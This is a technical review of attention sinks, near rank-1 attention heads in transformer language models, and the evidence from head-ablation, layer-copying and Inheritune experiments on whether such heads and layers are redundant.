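Massive activations and softmax can both help explain sinks. Massive activations explain how later tokens come to attend to the first one, and softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to 1 explains why a model would benefit from this. Shi and colleagues present sinks as a result of massive activations "rather than an artifact of the softmax operation", but the sinks disappeared in experiments that removed the sum-to-1 rule by replacing softmax with ReLU or a sigmoid, which is evidence that softmax matters.

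The results on position also seem to conflict. In GPT-2, replacing the first position's vector almost eliminates the sink even though the first token still attends only to itself, so an unmixed value vector is not enough to create a sink in that model. In the five RoPE models, changing the first key's position has little effect, but forcing other tokens to attend only to themselves creates new sinks. The simplest explanation is that models identify the first token using whichever signal their architecture provides.

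Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues consider them necessary for learning from long texts, while Sanyal and colleagues treat collapsed attention as an inefficiency. Shi and colleagues take a middle position, based on experiments that masked some or all of the first token's coordinates before each attention step from layer 7 onwards. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking a tenth of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all of them reduced it to 37.9.

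However, when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the full mask, it scored 62.2. Most of the damage therefore came from removing the first token's signal from a model trained to rely on it. The fine-tuned model may still have used the first token as a sink. A fully masked first token has a score of zero and a value vector of zero, so a head could still direct its attention there by giving all the other tokens negative scores.

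### Near rank-1 attention before training

Some attention matrices can be close to rank 1 before a model has learned anything, though not in the same way. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied softmax attention with random weights. They proved that as the number of tokens T grows, the largest singular value approaches 1 and the second shrinks like

2σ/√T

where σ is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean.

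A matrix can fail the 90 per cent test for near rank 1 even as its second singular value shrinks. If σ is 0.5, the second value falls from about 0.1 at 100 tokens to 0.01 at 10,000. But there are then a hundred times as many small singular values, and their squares still add up to about σ², or 0.25. The first direction's share is therefore 1/(1 + σ²), or 80 per cent, at both lengths. It reaches 90 per cent only if σ is at most a third, as it would be with sufficiently small starting weights. Nait Saada and colleagues' proof that a stable rank approaches 1 applies to the covariance matrix of the layer's output, not to this matrix.

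The proof assumes that the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, that the weights are random and Gaussian, and that there is no causal mask. It also treats the exponentiated scores as independent. Li and Yao object that independence doesn't describe trained models. It can't be exactly true of untrained models either, because the rank of a score matrix is at most the head size, so in a text with more tokens than that, some scores determine others. Nait Saada and colleagues found the same gap between the first two singular values in untrained BERT-type encoders on real text, so the gap doesn't depend on these assumptions holding exactly.

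These encoders have no causal mask, and before training, their attention rows are alike because each spreads its weight almost evenly. In a trained GPT-style model, the rows are alike because they concentrate on the first token. The largest singular value distinguishes the two cases, since at 100 tokens it is about 1 for an even spread without a mask and about 10 for a sink. With a causal mask, evenly spread attention fails the 90 per cent test, so random attention doesn't explain the near rank-1 heads in GPT-2 or LLaMA. In BERT, however, some near rank-1 structure could remain from the start of training.

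### Whether a collapsed head can recover

Sanyal and colleagues argue that a collapsed head is hard to reverse through training. Under their theorem, if every row of a head's attention matrix puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the same token, the matrix's second singular value is at most ε√(2T) and the gradients to the query and key weights shrink in proportion to ε.

The first part has a short proof. Suppose the first token is the sink, and let D be the attention matrix minus a perfect sink, whose rows are all (1, 0, …, 0). In each row of D, the first entry is at most ε in size, and the other entries are nonnegative and add up to at most ε, so their squares add up to at most ε². The squares of the whole row therefore add up to at most 2ε², and those of all T rows to at most 2Tε². The Frobenius norm of D is the square root of this total, so it is at most ε√(2T), and the largest singular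 value of D is no larger than that norm. The second singular value of the attention matrix is its smallest distance to any matrix of rank 1, where distance is the largest singular value of the difference. Since the perfect sink has rank 1, the second singular value is at most ε√(2T).

With 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the second singular value is at most 0.14, while the largest is at least 9.9. The second direction therefore contributes at most about 0.02 per cent as much to the sum of squares as the first.

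When softmax gives a token weight a, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's score is a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when a is 0.99, so changing a dominant token's score has little effect on its weight. Sanyal and colleagues show that the gradient for a row of scores is at most 2ε times the gradient for its attention weights, and that the same factor applies to the gradients for the query and key weights. They conclude that collapse is "sticky" because these gradients are too small for the head to recover.

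The theorem assumes a head that has already collapsed, so it can explain at most why collapse persists, not how it began. It also applies to one text at a time. A head that collapses on Wikipedia but is active on code, like head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, still gets normal gradients from code. Even on a text where every row has collapsed, the bound doesn't cover the value and output weights. The first token's value vector gets a gradient from every row that attends to it, so the shrinking that Guo and colleagues describe can continue.

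Small gradients also don't necessarily lead to small updates. Sanyal and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If all the gradients for a weight become a hundred times smaller, its updates eventually return to about their previous size.

AdamW also applies weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every step. With the learning rates and decay that Sanyal and colleagues list for GPT-2 Medium, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about a fifth of its starting size over the 100,000 training steps. If the query and key weights shrank this way, they would produce smaller scores and the sink would weaken. So if a sink is still strong at the end of training, it is more likely that gradients maintained it than that training had stopped changing it.

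### Strong and weak score directions

Li and Yao look to a head's attention scores to explain its low rank. They assume that a few singular directions of the score matrix are strong, which they call spikes, while the rest form a weak bulk. They make this assumption because the score matrices they measured in GPT-2 have a moderate stable rank that doesn't grow in proportion to text length.

They then simplify the score matrix by placing its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … on the diagonal and setting every other score to zero. Without a causal mask, token i in a text of T tokens gives itself the weight

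e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + T − 1)

A token attends mostly to itself if its score sᵢ is above the logarithm of T, which is about 6.9 at 1,024 tokens. At that length, a token with sᵢ = 10 gives itself 96 per cent of its weight, and one with sᵢ = 3 gives itself only 2 per cent. Tokens with low scores spread their weight almost evenly, so their rows are nearly identical. If k tokens attend mostly to themselves, the attention matrix has about k + 1 singular values close to 1, and the rest approach zero as the text gets longer. With a causal mask, the evenly spread rows are no longer nearly identical, so the stable rank grows like the logarithm of T.

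The model roughly reproduces the overall distribution of singular values. For GPT-2, the median gap between the real and modelled distributions, measured as the average difference between corresponding singular values, falls from 0.30 at 64 tokens to 0.09 at 1,024. But most singular values are small, so this average depends little on the largest ones. The model still does not reproduce the near rank-1 structure. Its median stable rank at 1,024 tokens is 27.5, compared with 1.18 in the real GPT-2.

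The main reason is that the model discards which tokens each strong direction connects. Li and Yao acknowledge that score matrices with the same singular values can produce very different attention. For example, suppose a head has an attention sink at 1,024 tokens, where every token gives the first one a score of 10 and all others a score of 0. Before the mask, the score matrix has a single non-zero singular value, 320. In the real attention matrix, every row puts at least 95 per cent of its weight on the first token, so the stable rank is close to 1. The model instead moves the whole 320 to the first token's score with itself. Because that token can attend only to itself, the strong score has no effect, and every other token spreads its weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

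## Testing redundancy by removing heads

The attention matrix alone doesn't show whether a head is redundant, because a head with a near rank-1 matrix can still have an output that differs from token to token. Researchers test for redundancy by ablation, which means removing the head and measuring how much performance changes. In 2019, Voita et al. and Michel et al. found that they could remove many heads from trained transformers with little loss in performance. More recent studies repeat the test on current language models and choose which heads to remove using measures such as the sink score or the size of the head's output.

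### The steps of a removal test

1. Give each head a score that should predict whether the model can do without it.
2. Remove the heads that the score ranks as most dispensable, a few per cent at a time.
3. Remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, and repeat this with several random sets.
4. Measure performance on varied tasks, including some that require long written answers, and report the largest share of heads the model can lose within a stated tolerance.

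The random sets are a baseline for the sink score. If removing a random tenth of the heads does as little damage as removing the tenth with the highest sink scores, the score is no better than chance at finding redundant heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which removes between 1 and 20 per cent of heads, uses three random sets for one measure of performance and sixteen for another.

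Comparing against random heads can also make a score look better than it is, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found three such "universal heads" in the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing any one of them lowers the model's average result on four general benchmarks by 13 to 38 points. A random tenth of the model's 1,024 heads has a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. A score that mostly selects heads in deep layers could therefore beat the random sets just by avoiding the first two layers. To prevent this, one can draw as many random heads from each layer as the score selects there.

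One of the universal heads, head 31 in layer 0, attends overwhelmingly to the beginning-of-sequence token. Its attention matrix is therefore probably near rank 1, yet removing it lowers scores by 47 points on code and 13 on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later layers form their sinks, but they haven't tested this.

The same study shows why the tasks need to be varied. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 41 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model solves in writing, but by only 1 point on the general benchmarks. Two of the heads accounted for most of the GSM8K loss. On the general benchmarks alone, all five would have seemed nearly redundant. The effect can also differ among the general benchmarks. In Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, removing one particular head lowers MMLU accuracy to about chance but hardly affects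 the others.

### Zeroing a head or replacing its output with the average

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. For a head with a first-token sink, this removes the first token's weighted value vector, Aᵢ₁v₁, and the other tokens' contributions. In later layers, v₁ is nearly the same for every text. If the head also gives the first token about 95 per cent of its attention in every row, it adds a nearly constant vector at every position of every text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such a vector an implicit bias.

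Later layers may have learned to rely on the constant part of a head's output, so zeroing the head could harm the model even if the head carries no information from one token to another. The alternative is to replace the output with its average over many texts, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation around it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference this way. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), using the average also reduces the risk of creating activations that never occur in normal operation.

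Running both versions gives more information than either one alone:

| Loss from zeroing | Loss from averaging | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The model needs neither the constant nor the variation |
| Large | Small | The model needs the constant, but a stored vector could supply it |
| Large | Large | The model needs the part of the output that varies |

Averaging the output of a perfect sink changes nothing, because the output is already constant. Such a head doesn't need to compute attention, so the only thing left to test is whether the model works as well without that constant.

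#### Whether models need the constant

The evidence is mixed on whether models need the constant that attention sinks supply. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), earlier experiments found that setting the massive activations to zero severely damages a model, while setting them to their average does little harm. The damage may not come only from losing a constant, because these activations are in the residual stream, where they also help later heads recognise the first token. Zeroing them can therefore destroy the sinks, along with any constant that the sinks supply.

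*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* also compares GPT-2 models trained with standard attention to models trained with an extra learned key and value in every head. The two versions performed equally well, but the massive activations disappeared in the models with the extra key and value. Su and colleagues take this as confirmation that sinks are a learned bias. The result also fits the no-op explanation, because an idle head can attend to a learned key with a short value vector, which adds little to the head's output.

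A more direct test is to zero only the first token's value vector, which removes the constant and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and found a negligible loss of performance, which suggests that the constant matters little in the language models they tested.

A sink's contribution may matter more in other kinds of model. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. One kind has a very short value vector, less than a fifth of the usual length in one model, and zeroing that vector has little effect. The other has a value vector of ordinary length and adds a substantial shared update to all the tokens. Removing that update changes the model's final representations, but replacing the value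 vector with another sink's does much less damage. Both kinds can produce the same attention matrix. The ratios of 0.05 to 0.30 that Mudarisov and colleagues measured in language models are closer to those of the first kind.

Removing an attention sink leaves the head active, whereas zeroing the head removes its contribution to the residual stream. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) zeroed the largest coordinate of the sink tokens' keys in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. This largely eliminated attention to the sink, and accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent on one video benchmark and from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent on another. The heads attended to other tokens instead, which probably added noise to the residual stream.

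Most of the results below come from zeroing. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zeroing over averaging because averaging hardly distinguished one group of heads from another in a pilot experiment. The paper treats a large loss only as evidence that the model depends on the head in some way. Without an averaging test, one can't tell whether the model depends on the constant part of the head's output or the part that varies.

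### One head or many, fixed or chosen for each text

Removing heads one at a time can make too many of them look redundant. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one has no effect, but removing both can have a serious effect. The heads' constant outputs also add up. If 100 heads each add a vector of length 0.1 in the same direction, removing one shifts the residual stream by 0.1 and removing all of them shifts it by 10.

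Bair and colleagues found that the effects of removing heads individually don't fully predict the effect of removing them together. They ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much GSM8K accuracy fell when each was removed alone, then removed the top five together. Accuracy fell by 48 points. When they instead chose five heads by measuring every remaining head again after each removal, accuracy fell by 55 points.

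The second search takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. A method that needs fewer evaluations is to remove many random sets of heads and fit a regression that estimates each head's effect. With 100 evaluations, this found five heads whose removal lowered performance by 48 points. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects add up, so it works well for finding a few important heads but can't show that the rest are dispensable as a group.

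Researchers also have to decide whether to remove the same heads on every text. Removing a fixed set tests whether a smaller model would work. If they instead choose heads separately for each text, they measure how many are idle on that text, which can be far more than could be removed permanently. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's heads are each idle on half of all texts and essential on the other half. Researchers could remove an average of 20 per cent of the model's heads per text, but could not permanently remove any of that 40 per cent.

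### Removing heads afresh for every question

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the second approach. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14.8 billion parameters, and scored every head in 12 ways. Six of the scores are:

- average attention to the first token
- average entropy of the attention rows
- length of the first token's value vector
- average length of all the value vectors
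- size of the head's output at the last token
- average size of its output over all tokens

The other six scores divide each of these by the layer average. For each score, the researchers tried seven thresholds, chosen to select between 0 and 30 per cent of heads. On each MMLU question, they zeroed the heads that met the threshold on that question and compared the results with zeroing heads at random. They then looked for the largest average share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original model's.

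With the score based on attention to the first token, this share averaged 4.6 per cent over the 14 models. With the best of the other scores for each model, it averaged 12.2 per cent. They repeated the experiment on PIQA and WinoGrande:

| Benchmark | 14 models, first-token score | 14 models, best other score | Llama-3.1-8B, first-token score | Llama-3.1-8B, best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
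| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 17.1% |

The comparison favours the other scores, because there are eleven of them and the table uses whichever did best for each model on the benchmark itself. But their advantage doesn't come from this selection alone. Average output size relative to the layer was the best score on MMLU for 8 of the 14 models. In a separate comparison on three models, an average of 8.6 per cent of heads could be removed using this score alone, compared with 2.6 per cent using the first-token score. The first-token score did best for only 3 of the 14, by 1.2 percentage points at most.

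Individual PIQA figures are less reliable. With the first-token score, no heads were removable in Llama-3.1-8B, but 31 per cent were in its chat version. PIQA has far fewer questions than MMLU's 14,042, and the sampling error of a PIQA score is about one percentage point, as large as the tolerance. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions cancels part of this error, but a few answers can still determine whether a threshold passes.

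Fine-tuning also changed the share of heads that could be removed on MMLU. In OLMo-2-7B, it rose from 8 per cent in the base model to between 19 and 21 per cent in the three fine-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed the distributions of the head scores. Models with similar score distributions can therefore differ considerably in the share of heads that can be removed.

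These tests don't cover generated text, because the model reads each question once and the benchmark compares the probabilities of the possible answers. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that in generation, wrongly zeroing a single head could spoil the rest of the answer. Their best score also saves no computation, because it measures the size of a head's output, which has to be computed first.

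### Why output size predicts removability better

Zeroing a head removes its output vector from the layer's sum. If that vector is short compared with those of the other heads, the sum hardly changes. Attention to the first token is a less direct measure of this effect because it leaves out the value vectors and how the rest of the head's attention is distributed.

When the first token's value vector is close to zero, attention to it only scales the head's output down, as Fu and colleagues point out. A weight of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the average of the other value vectors. The output can still be large if those vectors are long. For example, suppose the first token's value vector is zero in two heads. One head gives the first token 85 per cent of its attention and the rest to a token whose value vector has length 4, so its output has length 0.6. The other gives the first token 30 per cent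 and the rest to a token whose value vector has length 0.2, so its output has length 0.14. Choosing which head to remove by sink score would remove the first, although its output is more than four times as large.

The sink score also misses heads that are idle for other reasons. In the four OLMo-2 models, which often have two sinks, the first-token score identified at most 2.1 per cent of heads as removable on MMLU, while the best other score identified at least 8.3 per cent. Idle heads have small outputs wherever their sinks are, so measuring output size detects them.

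A head with a small average output can still matter. Averaging over tokens can hide a head that produces a large output at a few positions and almost nothing elsewhere. The output matrix could also enlarge some directions more than others before the result reaches the residual stream. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked this second possibility by measuring the size after the output matrix on three models. The average removable share was 8.3 per cent, close to the 8.6 per cent from the original measure, so the output matrix makes little difference here.

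### Removing a fixed set of sink heads

Sok and colleagues first removed heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B one at a time. Removing a head with a high sink score changed MMLU accuracy little. Removing a head with a low score had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy, especially in Gemma-3-4B, which has only 272 heads. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a head sometimes reduced accuracy even though sink scores were fairly high. This is consistent with the universal head that Bair and colleagues found in layer 0.

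Single-head tests on another model gave less favourable results. Yoo and colleagues removed heads individually from Qwen2.5-Omni and measured accuracy on a benchmark of hallucinations about video and audio. They report results for six heads with sink scores between 0.66 and 0.88. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points for three of the heads and fell by 1.8 to 3.9 points for the other three, including the one with the highest sink score. These six are selected examples, so they don't show how often removal helps or hurts, but they do show that a high sink score doesn't guarantee redundancy.

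Sok and colleagues then removed many heads at once. They ranked the heads by their sink scores on MMLU questions without worked examples and permanently zeroed each selected head's part of the output matrix. They left the first and last layers intact and did not retrain or rescale the models.

#### What the pruning ratio counts

They report results at pruning ratios such as 0.125 but don't define the ratio for heads. We can infer the definition from an appendix on the overlap between pruning methods. Overlap is the number of heads that both methods remove, divided by the number that at least one removes. For Gemma-3-4B at a ratio of 0.125, the three overlaps are 0.2188, 0.1250 and 0.3438, which are 7/32, 4/32 and 11/32 rounded to four decimal places.

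Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers of eight heads, or 32 layers without the first and last. The overlap fractions make sense if each method removes one head per layer, so that the overlap in each layer is 0 or 1 and the reported figure is the average over 32 layers. If each method had chosen 32 heads from the whole model, an overlap of 0.125 would require them to share 7.1 heads, which is impossible. The figures at a ratio of 0.25 likewise fit removing two heads per layer.

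At a ratio of 0.125, the method therefore appears to remove an eighth of the heads in every layer except the first and last. This is 32 of 272 heads in Gemma-3-4B and, by the same rule, 136 of 1,152 in Qwen3-4B and 120 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 12 per cent in each. The ratio can't be a share of all the model's parameters, as it is in one of the paper's tests on whole layers. In that test, a ratio of 0.125 required removing the attention from 23 of Gemma's 34 layers, which brought accuracy close to chance.

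The method removes an eighth of the heads in every layer, so the removed heads are not simply the strongest sinks in the model. It keeps many sink heads in deep layers where most heads have sinks, and it may remove active heads from early layers where few do.

#### Different losses on different tasks

The table gives scores before and after pruning at a ratio of 0.125. The multiple-choice score is an average over eight benchmarks, HumanEval tests programming, and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

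| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.392 → 0.263 | 0.348 → 0.341 | 0.605 → 0.588 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.427 → 0.402 | 0.747 → 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.491 → 0.445 | 0.366 → 0.329 | 0.704 → 0.634 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 → 0.643 | 0.861 → 0.317 | 0.750 → 0.543 | 0.442 → 0.376 |

Removing about 12 per cent of the heads in Qwen3-4B cuts its accuracy on GSM8K by almost two thirds, although those heads look redundant when judged by multiple choice alone. After pruning, Gemma-3-12B keeps 93 per cent of its GSM8K accuracy. Sok and colleagues report its multiple-choice results only at a ratio of 0.25, where the average falls from 0.716 to 0.694.

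Pruning also harms long-document summarisation more than multiple-choice performance. On GovReport, a set of government reports, it lowers Gemma-3-4B's score from 0.270 to 0.140, while the model's multiple-choice average falls by less than a point.

Perplexity doesn't predict these losses either. On Wikipedia text, it rises by 46 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and by only 15 per cent in Qwen3-4B, yet Llama keeps 91 per cent of its GSM8K accuracy and Qwen 37 per cent.

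The losses on GSM8K may occur because errors accumulate in long answers. If pruning adds a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error at each token, a 100-token solution avoids such errors only 37 per cent of the time, while a multiple-choice answer is hardly affected. The losses may also occur because Sok and colleagues chose the heads on MMLU. A head that computes sums may attend mostly to the first token on a history question, and performance on GSM8K can depend on very few heads. The quota may also have led to the removal of active heads from early layers. Repeating the selection on maths problems, and without the quota, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

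Sok and colleagues compared selecting heads by sink score with two other methods, which select heads by the size of their weights or by a combination of weights and activations. Selection by sink score did best on GSM8K and HumanEval for all four models, but the combined measure did better on TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They did not test removing heads at random, so it isn't clear how much of the result comes from the sink score and how much from the models' general tolerance for losing an eighth of their heads.

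### Near rank-1 heads and removable heads

Sanyal and colleagues found that about 49 per cent of the heads in LLaMA-3 8B are near rank 1. The removal tests used its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers and heads:

| Study | How it selects heads | Texts | Share of heads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Approximate rank | 100 tokens of web text | 49% | No heads removed |
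| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Attention to the first token, for each question | MMLU with five examples | 8.6% | MMLU within 1% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Relative output size, for each question | MMLU with five examples | 17.1% | MMLU within 1% |
| Sok and colleagues | Sink score, fixed set | MMLU without examples | About 12% | Multiple choice down 0.4 points, GSM8K down 4.6 |
| Sok and colleagues | Sink score, fixed set | MMLU without examples | About 23% | Multiple choice down 4.2 points, MMLU down 12.9 |

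Dividing 17 by 49 does not show that about a third of near rank-1 heads are redundant, because neither removal study selected heads by rank or reported how many of the removed heads were near rank 1. The 17 per cent could consist entirely of such heads or include many others. The texts also differ greatly in length, and a head that is near rank 1 on a 100-token web text may not be on a 3,000-token exam prompt.

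The removable share is also only the largest found using any one of the tested scores, and a better score might reveal more removable heads. The share depends on the tolerance too, so a study that accepted a loss of 3 per cent would report a higher figure.

The result for the first-token score is the most relevant to near rank-1 heads, because on each question this score selects the heads with the strongest first-token sinks, which are probably near rank 1. Zeroing more than 8.6 per cent of heads by this score pushed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B outside the 1 per cent tolerance. If half of its heads are near rank 1 on these prompts too, zeroing all of them would probably cause a noticeable loss. Their attention could still be redundant, because the model's accuracy may depend only on the constants they add. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages would test this, but Sandoval-Segura and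 colleagues did not do so.

A direct test would measure the approximate rank of every head in LLaMA-3 8B on several kinds of text and select the heads that are near rank 1 on nearly all of them. It would then remove growing shares of these heads, once by zeroing and once by averaging, and compare the losses with those from removing random heads in the same layers. The tasks would have to include written maths solutions and long documents as well as multiple-choice questions.

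## Testing whole layers by reuse and retraining

Removing heads from a trained model tests whether that model still needs them. Sanyal and colleagues instead tested whether the weights of lazy layers, in which every head has collapsed, help another model learn. They copied layers from trained GPT-2 models into smaller ones, trained the smaller models, and concluded that lazy layers hold "minimal transferable knowledge". They then developed Inheritune, a training method that builds a smaller model from the early layers of a larger one.

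### Copying layers into a smaller model

They first trained a 12-layer GPT-2 Small for 100,000 steps on OpenWebText. They then built four models of four layers each. Three started with the weights of a different third of the trained model, and one started with random weights. All four trained for 100,000 steps on the same data. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of held-out text, so lower is better:

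| Starting weights | Average MaxRank | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4 | 8.40 | 3.22 | 25.0 |
| Layers 5–8 | 9.48 | 3.19 | 24.3 |
| Layers 9–12 (lazy) | 1.22 | 3.23 | 25.3 |
| Random | – | 3.25 | 25.8 |

The loss for the lazy layers is 0.02 below that for random weights and only 0.01 above that for layers 1–4, which have a high rank. Sanyal and colleagues describe the lazy layers as performing much like random weights. If an improvement of 0.02 is too small to count as useful knowledge, then layers 1–4, with an improvement of 0.03, hardly contain any either, and only layers 5–8 do clearly better than random weights.

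As expected, the loss rises as the average MaxRank falls, but not in proportion. From layers 5–8 to layers 1–4, the average MaxRank falls by about 1 and the loss rises by 0.03. From layers 1–4 to the lazy layers, the average MaxRank falls by about 7 and the loss rises by 0.01. Each starting point also has only one loss, so differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

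The differences were clearer in larger models. Sanyal and colleagues built a 12-layer model from half the layers of GPT-2 Medium and an 18-layer model from half the layers of GPT-2 Large, and trained both for 10,000 steps. Models that started from the early half learned much faster than models with random weights, while those that started from deeper layers did about as well as the models with random weights. Training stopped at a tenth of the usual length, so the test shows only how quickly the models learn at first.

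The result for Medium is also weak evidence about collapse. Only three of that model's last 12 layers have rank-1 attention, so if the 12-layer model started from the deeper half, at least nine of its layers were not lazy by the paper's definition. Something other than complete attention collapse must explain most of their poor transfer.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A layer learns to process the vectors that earlier layers produce. Layers 9–12 of GPT-2 Small were trained on token vectors that eight layers had already changed, but in the four-layer model they receive bare token embeddings.

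The copied heads may not be collapsed after the move. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink in OpenAI's GPT-2 depends partly on the first layer's MLP, and layers 9–12 don't receive that MLP's output when they sit directly above the embeddings. Many heads in these layers would then probably start training without a sink, so the experiment would test weights copied from collapsed heads in heads that are no longer collapsed.

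Unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation, because layers 5–8 also moved and still did best. But they moved four positions instead of eight, so their usual inputs may have been closer to the embeddings.

Sanyal and colleagues ran another test that keeps the late layers in their own positions. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, then a second model of the same size in which layers 16–24 started with the first model's weights and layers 1–15 started with random weights. The second model did clearly worse than one trained entirely from scratch.

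The late layers did worse than random weights, which is a stronger result than the claim needs. If they merely contained nothing useful, they should have done about as well. Collapsed heads may be hard to retrain, as the vanishing-gradient theorem suggests. Another possible reason is that these layers still received unfamiliar inputs, because the 15 layers below them were random. Repeating the test with a block of middle layers would help decide between these explanations. If high-rank layers also did worse than random when surrounded by untrained ones, collapse would not be the cause.

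### How Inheritune works

A fairer test leaves the early layers in place, removes the late ones and retrains what remains, so that every surviving layer keeps its usual inputs. Inheritune does this in the following steps:

1. Train a large reference model, or take an existing one.
2. Copy its token embeddings, its prediction head and the first half of its layers into a smaller model.
3. Train the smaller model for 100,000 steps.
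4. If its validation loss is still higher than the reference model's, add the next two layers from the reference model and train for another 100,000 steps.
5. Repeat step 4 until the smaller model does at least as well as the reference model.

GPT-2 Large and XLarge needed one round. GPT-2 Medium needed three, with losses of 2.87 at 12 layers, 2.84 at 14 and 2.81 at 16.

The table compares Inheritune with ordinary training from random weights ("scratch") and with stacking, an older method. Stacking trains a shallow model from scratch, doubles its depth by adding a copy of its layers on top, and trains it again. Unlike Inheritune, it doesn't need a large reference model. The last column gives the total training compute, calculated here as layers times steps, in units of one layer trained for 100,000 steps. The total includes the reference model for Inheritune and the shallow model for stacking,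 but leaves out the embeddings and prediction head.

| Model | Layers | Training | Validation loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 24 | Scratch (reference) | 2.81 | 24 |
| | 16 | Scratch | 2.86 | 16 |
| | 16 | Scratch, twice as long | 2.83 | 32 |
| | 16 | Stacking | 2.84 | 24 |
| | 16 | Inheritune | 2.81 | 66 |
| Large | 36 | Scratch (reference) | 2.85 | 36 |
| | 18 | Scratch | 2.97 | 18 |
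| | 18 | Scratch, twice as long | 2.84 | 36 |
| | 18 | Stacking | 2.87 | 27 |
| | 18 | Inheritune | 2.80 | 54 |
| XLarge | 48 | Scratch (reference) | 2.65 | 48 |
| | 24 | Scratch | 2.69 | 24 |
| | 24 | Scratch, twice as long | 2.62 | 48 |
| | 24 | Stacking | 2.65 | 36 |
| | 24 | Inheritune | 2.64 | 72 |

At all three sizes, the Inheritune model has half or two thirds as many layers as the reference model and predicts text at least as well. The smaller XLarge model also averages 55.5 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.9 per cent for the full one. When Sanyal and colleagues trained on FineWeb without repeating any data, two 16-layer Inheritune models again scored slightly higher than their 24-layer and 32-layer references.

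Inheritune needs little compute if the reference model already exists. The 18-layer Large model then takes 18 units of training compute and reaches a lower loss than any other model of its size in the table. The advantage is much less clear if the compute used to train the reference model is included. The 24-layer XLarge model trained from scratch for twice as long reaches a loss of 2.62, better than Inheritune's 2.64, with two thirds of the total compute.

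Medium may not need as much training. In an ablation, Sanyal and colleagues copied the attention and MLP weights of the first 16 layers all at once and trained for 100,000 steps. The loss was 2.80, so the rounds at 12 and 14 layers don't seem to have helped. Without them, the total training would be 40 instead of 66.

### Whether collapse explains the gains

Sanyal and colleagues attribute Inheritune's success to fewer collapsed layers. The 16-layer Medium model has no lazy layers, while its reference model has three. For XLarge, 22 of the 24 later layers are lazy in the reference model, compared with 2 of 12 in the smaller model. But the smaller models also differ from their references in depth and in how much training their weights have received, and either difference could explain the lower loss.

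Some of the reference models were probably too large for their training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a fixed amount of training compute gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. The batch sizes that Sanyal and colleagues list imply about 111 tokens per parameter for Medium, 17 for Large and 9 for XLarge. The 36-layer Large ended with a higher loss than the 24-layer Medium (2.85 versus 2.81).

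The models trained from scratch for twice as long support this explanation. Training half the layers for twice as many steps takes the same compute as training the full model once, and the half-depth model did better at both larger sizes: 2.84 against 2.85 for Large and 2.62 against 2.65 for XLarge. Matching these two reference models at half the depth therefore doesn't require copying any weights. A rank profile of the 24-layer model that reached 2.62 would be a useful control. If that model also has few lazy layers, lower depth or longer training is enough to reduce collapse; if it has many, a model can do well despite them.

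Medium is the better evidence for Inheritune because its reference model had plenty of data and benefited from its extra depth. A 16-layer model trained from scratch for twice as long reached only 2.83, while the 16-layer Inheritune model matched the full model's 2.81. However, this doesn't show that lazy layers are especially dispensable. At most three of the eight layers Inheritune left out were lazy, so at least five layers with higher-rank attention were dispensable too.

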